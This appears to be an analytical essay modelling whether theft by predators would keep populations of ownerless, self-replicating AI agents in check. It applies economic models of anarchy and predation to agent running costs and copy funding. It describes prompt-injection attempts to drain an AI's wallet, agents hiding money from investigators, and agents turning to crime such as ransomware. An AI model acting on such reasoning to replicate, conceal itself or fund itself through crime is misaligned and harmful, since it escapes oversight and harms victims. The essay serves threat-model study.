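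Truth Terminal is the best-known example of how much money attention can bring. Andy Ayrey, a researcher, built the chatbot on an open model and let it post on X. Lazar (2024) recounts in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that the investor Marc Andreessen gave it about $50,000 in bitcoin. Later, someone created a token called GOAT, inspired by one of the chatbot's running jokes, and an X user asked for the chatbot's wallet address to send it some. By October 20, 2024, Truth Terminal had about 1.93 million GOAT, worth just over $1 million at the market price.

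At $50 a month, an agent would need more than 80 years to earn as much as Andreessen gave Truth Terminal. But Truth Terminal's money came from a rich admirer and a speculative craze, and another agent couldn't count on either. The token's price also plunged once because a spelling mistake led someone to conclude, wrongly, that Truth Terminal was not really an AI. The blogging agent with the $30 budget also wrote in public, including 45 articles on one site, but had almost no income. Lobstar Wilde's wallet refilled after its mistake because people found the story funny, which is much the same reason Truth Terminal got rich.

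Truth Terminal's fame also attracted people who wanted its money. Lazar reports that many used prompt injection to try to make it send them its funds. Fooling the chatbot was not enough, because only Ayrey could move the money. An ownerless agent would have no one else controlling its payments, unless it paid a protection service to co-sign them.

An agent could try to become famous under one name and keep its savings in a wallet not publicly tied to that name. But anyone can follow transfers on a public blockchain, so the agent would have to hide the connection carefully. Speculators might also lose interest if they could no longer see the agent's money.

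### Running costs and honest surplus in late 2026

An agent's running cost depends mostly on which model it uses and how often. The agents on DX Terminal Pro used about 70 billion tokens in 21 days, or roughly 29 million per agent per month, and each made about 100 decisions a day. The table compares this with two other estimates.

| Basis for the estimate | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| 29 million tokens at an illustrative $0.50 per million, for a cheap model | About $14 |
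| 29 million tokens at an illustrative $5 per million, for a better model | About $143 |
| A cheap model running all day at about $1 an hour, a price cited by Qu and colleagues | About $720 |
| The blogging agent's reported budget of $30 a day | About $900 |

A small server and transaction fees might add $5 to $10, so a reasonable range for running costs is about $20 to $900 a month. An agent that ran only a few times a day could spend less, and one that ran a leading model around the clock could spend far more.

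How much an agent has left from honest trading after running costs is much less certain. Excluding income from fame or crime, the result ranges roughly from a loss of $900 to a gain of $200 a month, and most agents probably lose money. The low end is based on the blogging agent, which lost about $880 a month. The high end is based on an agent that earned $200 from blog posts in one week. If it earned nothing for the rest of the month and kept its running costs to $20, it would have about $180 left. It would have nearly $850 left if it earned as much every week, but there is no evidence that it could.

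The two ends of this range come from one unverified blog and one good week for a different agent. The trading results are better documented, but they come from contests that lasted weeks and mostly used much larger balances. Profitable agents may have no reason to publish their accounts, so the true upper limit could be higher.

An agent that loses money on honest work will eventually run out and stop, even if nobody robs it. With $200 in its wallet and no income, it would last about a week if it spent $900 a month, or ten months if it spent $20 a month. Agents that last on honest work must at least break even, so the relevant range for their surplus is about $0 to $200 a month. The hypothetical agent that clears $50 is well within that range.

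## Would theft outrun honest earnings?

Theft would keep ownerless agents scarce if predators emptied them faster than the agents could fund new copies from their honest surplus. Whether that happens depends on how much an agent saves each month, how much a copy costs to fund, and the share of agents that predators empty. Nobody has measured any of these well, but simple arithmetic shows which agents could withstand a lot of theft and which almost none.

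### The growth condition

Suppose that each agent saves its honest surplus, *s* dollars a month, until it can pay for a copy. A copy costs *F* dollars, which covers its first bills and whatever money it needs to start work. Each month predators empty a share *λ* of the agents, and an emptied agent stops. A population of 1,000 agents can then fund at most 1,000 × *s*/*F* copies a month, and it loses 1,000 × *λ* agents. It grows only if

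*s*/*F* > *λ*

Qu and colleagues give a similar condition for agents that people are trying to shut down, which is that copies must appear faster than takedowns remove them. Theft adds to the losses from takedowns, bans and software failures, so it can cause a population to shrink even when *λ* alone is below *s*/*F*.

A trader with $10,000 that earns 2 per cent a month makes $200. If its running costs are $100 a month, it can save the other $100. A copy needs its own $10,000 to trade with, so the trader can fund a hundredth of a copy each month. If thieves empty the accounts of more than 1 trader in 100 each month, the number of traders falls.

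An agent that sells a service might also clear $100 a month but need only $500 to fund a copy. It could then fund a fifth of a copy each month, so its population could lose up to 1 agent in 5 each month without shrinking.

The trader does so much worse because its money is its means of earning, and it has to keep that money where a thief can reach it. The service seller earns with its software and its customers, which it may still have after a thief has emptied its wallet. More capital would not help the trader much. If it holds *K*, earns a monthly return *r* and has running costs *c*, the loss rate it can bear is

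(*rK* − *c*)/*K* = *r* − *c*/*K*

With $100,000 instead of $10,000, its limit would rise from 1 to 1.9 per cent a month, but no amount of money would raise the limit to 2 per cent. Few agents have earned close to a steady 2 per cent a month.

Both limits assume that savings are safe from thieves. If each agent saves alone, a thief who empties an agent halfway to its next copy takes its savings too. The service seller needs five months to save $500. Every agent that lasts five months becomes two, so for the population to hold steady, at least half must last that long, which means losing no more than about 13 per cent of agents a month. For the trader, which needs 100 months, the limit is only about 0.7 per cent. Trading with its savings as well would cut the wait to about 55 months and raise the limit to about 1.2 per cent.

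| Hypothetical agent | Monthly surplus | Cost of a copy | Highest bearable loss rate, savings safe | Highest bearable loss rate, each agent saving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader with $10,000 | $100 | $10,000 | 1% a month | 0.7% a month |
| Service seller | $100 | $500 | 20% a month | 13% a month |
| Service seller at very low prices | $5 | $500 | 1% a month | 0.7% a month |
| Agent that only breaks even | $0 | $500 | None | None |

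The few known thefts from agents are consistent with a loss rate anywhere from 0.01 to 2 per cent a month. A trader might not survive losses in that range, while the service seller with a $100 surplus would survive comfortably. But competition could easily push prices down until a service seller clears only $5 a month, which would make it as vulnerable as the trader.

Theft might itself limit how far prices fall. If predators empty 2 per cent of agents a month and a copy costs $500, each agent must clear $10 a month for the population to hold steady. If ownerless agents do most of the work in a market and clear less than that, their numbers fall and customers have fewer sellers to choose from. Prices then recover, so the population settles at a smaller size instead of vanishing. If owned agents do most of the work, however, they set the price, and ownerless agents that cannot clear $10 a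 month at that price gradually disappear.

### Agents too poor to rob

A predator that has to pay for each attack will ignore wallets that hold too little to be worth attacking. In an earlier example, where an attack cost $5,000 to develop and worked on 100 agents, the smallest balance worth attacking was $104. A service seller that kept $50 in its wallet would be safe from such a predator, but if it started saving for a copy of itself, its balance would pass $104 within a month.

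A group of agents could avoid this by paying for copies together. If ten agents each kept $50 and contributed another $50 on the same day, twice a month, they could fund two copies a month without any wallet holding more than $100.

Having little money protects an agent less against thieves who don't choose their victims. Someone who has already published a malicious add-on to rob human traders pays almost nothing extra when an agent installs it, so even $20 is worth taking. A population of similar agents also becomes a better target as it grows. With the figures used earlier, a $50,000 attack on $200 wallets is profitable only if it works on about 510 agents. A family of near-identical agents might therefore grow to a few hundred before theft stopped its growth.

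### Reviving emptied agents

The growth condition counts an agent as lost once its wallet is emptied, but a shared fund could refill the wallet. Suppose the service seller keeps $50 of the $500 for a copy in its wallet, and the rest is spent on finding a host and keeping the agent running until its first customers pay. A thief who takes the $50 leaves most of that investment intact. If thieves emptied 20 per cent of wallets each month, refilling them would cost an average of $10 per agent. Each agent would still have $90 of its surplus for new copies, so the population would grow by 18 per cent a month instead of standing still.

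A shared fund does not help the traders, because refilling an emptied trader costs $10,000, as much as a new copy. At a loss rate of 1 per cent, the refills would use up the whole surplus.

The fund would also be worth much more to a thief than any single wallet. Qu and colleagues point out that a developer who shares a wallet with an agent's copies can stop them from operating or reproducing by withdrawing the money. A thief with the key could do the same. The agents could require several signatures for each payment, but the same trick might persuade all the copies to sign. Unless they fixed the weakness before refilling the fund, the thief could steal the new money too.

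### One attack on every copy

An average loss rate is misleading if the losses all come at once. Suppose a population grows by 10 per cent a month in normal times, but every two years a thief finds a trick that empties 90 per cent of the agents. Although the average loss is only 3.75 per cent a month, well below the growth rate, 1,000 agents would grow to about 9,850 in two years and then fall to about 985. An attack that emptied every agent would end the population no matter how fast it had grown, unless someone restarted it.

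Variety makes a large difference, even with the same average loss rate. If the same population consisted of ten equal groups with different weaknesses, and thieves hit each group once in the two years at different times, 1,000 agents would grow to about 3,800. This assumes that the other groups pay to rebuild each group that thieves empty.

### Predators with other victims

Cryptocurrency thieves could keep robbing ownerless agents at the same rate until none were left, because they would lose little income as the agents became scarce. A thousand agents with $200 each would hold $200,000 in total, less than 0.002 per cent of the cryptocurrency losses that Americans reported in 2025. In the simplest ecological models of predators and prey, by contrast, predators starve when prey becomes scarce, and the prey then recovers.

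Thieves would also have little reason to develop attacks for rogue agents while there were so few of them. These agents would mostly face tricks built for people and owned agents, and one that resisted those tricks might do well because so few other rogue agents existed.

New agents may also come from outside the population. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2003), in *Predator or Prey*, model extortion of private businesses in developing countries. They find that an economy can get stuck in a cycle of poverty and predation, and that societies with a low flow of new entrepreneurs are especially vulnerable. For ownerless agents, the flow would come from people who release them on purpose and from owners who die or lose interest. Suppose that 100 new agents arrive each month, that existing agents fund copies at a rate of 1 per cent, and that predators empty 5 per cent. The population settles where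 the arrivals make up the difference, at

100 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 2,500 agents

Theft outruns honest earnings in this example, yet thousands of ownerless agents remain for as long as people keep supplying them.

### Production without secure property

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which people can produce goods or take what others have produced, and no government stops them. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) argues that such a system can be orderly but is fragile, because it lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive.

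The returns to fighting depend on what Hirshleifer calls the decisiveness parameter. In the version of the formula that Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, sets out for two countries, the chance that country 1 wins is

*G*₁^*m* / (*G*₁^*m* + *G*₂^*m*)

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the amounts the two countries spend on arms and *m* is the decisiveness parameter. If one country spends twice as much as the other, it wins 59 per cent of the time when *m* is 0.5, 67 per cent when *m* is 1, and 89 per cent when *m* is 3. In Skaperdas's basic model, a higher *m* always leads both countries to spend more on arms and produce less.

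Ownerless agents seem to fail both of Hirshleifer's tests. Stealing from a wallet is probably very decisive, since a thief with the key can take everything, and most agents earn barely enough to cover their running costs. Failing the tests need not eliminate every agent, because Hirshleifer argues that anarchy can break down into a hierarchy or into what he calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds on to resources long enough to defend them. *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 2009), a book chapter based on the same argument, gives the example of fish in the open sea, which eat what they find and do not defend territories. A service seller that spends its income on computing as soon as it arrives lives in much the same way, but a trader cannot, because it has to hold capital to trade with.

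A second group of models explains why predators do not take everything. Grossman and Kim (2002), in *Predation, Efficiency, and Inequality*, let each person choose to be a producer or a predator, and let producers spend some of their resources on guarding what they make. As more people become predators, each of them takes less and producers guard more, until stealing pays no better than working. Let *θ* stand for how effective predators are. If few people are badly equipped for honest work, the number of predators per producer settles at *θ*, and a producer who could have made *K* in a world without theft ends up with

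*K* / (1 + *θ*)²

If *θ* is 0.25, there is one predator for every four producers. Each producer spends a fifth of its resources on guarding and loses a fifth of what it makes, which leaves it with 64 per cent of *K*. Each predator ends up with the same amount.

Grossman and Kim's producers can survive on any income, but agents have to cover their running costs. If an agent could earn $100 a month in a world without theft, the costs and losses from theft in this model would leave it with $64. It would still clear $44 a month if its running costs were $20, but it would go bankrupt if they were $70, even though the model predicts that plenty of production continues overall. The model may also underestimate the number of predators, because thieves who earn most of their money from people could keep robbing agents even when doing so paid very little.

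Property can be completely secure even without police. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish weapons from fortifications and examine cases in which nobody spends anything on weapons. Grossman (2001), in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, explains how this can happen. Owners will choose a defence strong enough to make an attack pointless if they commit to it before a would-be attacker decides what to do, and if attacking is hard enough compared with defending. A spending limit that no message can change is a commitment of this kind. It would deter thieves best if they could see it beforehand, for example in the public code of a smart contract.

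Grossman adds that a large enough fixed cost of attacking also makes property secure, even if the owner doesn't defend it. Very poor agents may be safe for the same reason. However, he doubts that high fixed costs explain every case of fully secure property. AI systems may also reduce the cost of developing attacks.

*Producers and Predators* (1998) finds that the number of predators depends fundamentally on whether people decide individually or collectively how much to spend on guarding. An agent that decides for itself may be satisfied with defences that send thieves to another agent. Copies that share their earnings would also lose money when a thief robs another copy, so they would have more reason to pay for defences that discourage theft altogether.

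A predator may also prefer regular payments to a single theft. Skaperdas shows that two sides will often agree on how to divide what they have, because fighting would destroy some of it. If a predator empties an agent's $200 wallet and the agent stops operating, the predator gets only that $200. If it instead demands $20 a month from an agent that clears $50, it will have more than $200 after eleven months, and the agent can keep operating. This works only if the predator can keep other thieves away, since a rival could empty the wallet first.

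A predator that protects its source of income from rivals begins to resemble a government. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes an early argument by the economist Gordon Tullock that the people best at using force would overpower the rest and impose a government, which might leave everyone better off. Later economists argued that repeated dealing and reputation could keep order without a government. Powell and Stringham regard how much order emerges as an empirical question, and nobody has yet observed a population of ownerless agents in which to test it.

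### Which agents would survive?

The calculations so far give every agent the same chance of being robbed. If some agents are better at avoiding theft and their copies inherit that ability, theft shrinks the population but also raises the share of agents that have the ability.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents are careless and lose 20 per cent of their number a month, while the other 100 are careful and lose 2 per cent. Both groups add 10 per cent a month by funding copies. The total falls to about 500 after 13 months, but the careful agents are growing by 8 per cent a month. After 30 months the total is above 1,000 again, and about 96 per cent of the agents are careful. Anyone who saw only the early fall might wrongly conclude that theft was solving the problem. Thieves could slow the recovery by learning to rob careful agents too.

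Some careful agents would survive by holding very little money, and others by hiding their wallets or using strict payment rules. But a hidden agent finds fewer customers, and an agent with strict rules may refuse honest ones. The survivors would therefore probably grow more slowly than careless agents would in a world without thieves. They would also be harder for the authorities to find or stop, because hiding money from thieves also hides it from investigators.

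An agent might also survive by attaching itself to a person. Under the tax arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, a copy pays its developer only once its balance passes a set level. This would keep the copy's wallet small and give the developer a reason to fix weaknesses and report thefts. If theft pushed most agents into arrangements like this, it would reduce the number of ownerless agents only by leading them to acquire owners.

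### Crime instead of honest work

In *Hyperdimensional*, Ball guesses that many self-sovereign agents will commit crimes or help others commit them, because gig work would barely cover their costs and crime sometimes pays much better. He suggests that, besides ordinary hacking and theft, agents could search large datasets for people's embarrassing secrets. He is very unsure how common crime would be compared with useful work, and thinks this depends partly on the incentives that laws and institutions create.

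Qu and colleagues describe how an agent could turn to crime without anyone intending it. As it adjusts its methods to earn more, it may discover that spam or phishing brings in more than lawful work. They expect good safety training to make this less likely but not to rule it out. Safety training does seem to work in some cases. One agent in Paras Chopra's simulation refused to cheat even though he had told it that it would die without money.

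Predators make honest work pay less, so theft could push agents towards crime much as a ban on ownerless agents would. Skaperdas's model gives one reason to expect this. The side that is worse at producing gives up less by arming itself, so it tends to specialise in force. If one country is four times as productive as the other and *m* is 1, the less productive country buys twice as many weapons and gets two-thirds of everything the two produce. Skaperdas warns that this does not always hold and that productive countries are sometimes powerful too. Still, agents that could earn only a few dollars a month honestly would have the least to lose by becoming thieves.

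Crime could support a large population of agents. Ransomware groups received an estimated $820 million in 2025. One per cent of that would cover running costs of $50 a month for about 13,700 agents for a year. If each agent made a profit of $500 a month from crime and a new copy cost $500, each could fund one copy a month, and the population could keep growing as long as it lost fewer than half its members a month.

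Criminal agents would also face dangers that honest ones do not. Their human victims can call the police, hosting companies would have more reason to close their accounts, and other criminals would try to cheat them. These losses could exceed what honest agents lose to thieves. But in that case, law enforcement would do more than thieves to limit the number of criminal agents. Theft might even make law enforcement's job harder if it removed the agents that earned money honestly, such as by selling translations, and left the ones that relied on fraud.

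A few surviving agents could still matter. Qu and colleagues argue that rarity would not make self-sovereign agents insignificant, and compare them to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which began on the fringe but had lasting effects.

### Where the stolen money goes

Money stolen from an agent's wallet pays for whatever the thief does next. Suppose thieves empty the wallets of 2 per cent of 1,000 agents each month and take $200 from each, for a total of $4,000 a month. If the thieves are people, most of that money probably stops circulating among ownerless agents. If they are AI systems that each cost $50 a month to run, the money can keep 80 of them operating or pay for a new $5,000 attack about every five weeks.

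The robbed agents might tolerate theft for a long time. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, model two families, one of which can live partly by robbing the other. While the predator family is much poorer than its prey, the prey tolerates some theft because stopping it would cost more. Over the generations the predators' wealth grows relative to the prey's, and the prey's property becomes less secure. Eventually the prey does better by paying for enough defence to deter attacks, but the expense makes its wealth grow more slowly than when it tolerated the thefts.

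Ownerless agents might follow the same path much faster, since an AI predator can copy itself as soon as it has the money. They might also never defend themselves effectively, because an agent that clears $5 a month may have no money for better security by the time it needs it, whereas the families in the model can always afford to switch. The predators would then have to find other victims, and they would already have the money and methods they gained by robbing agents.
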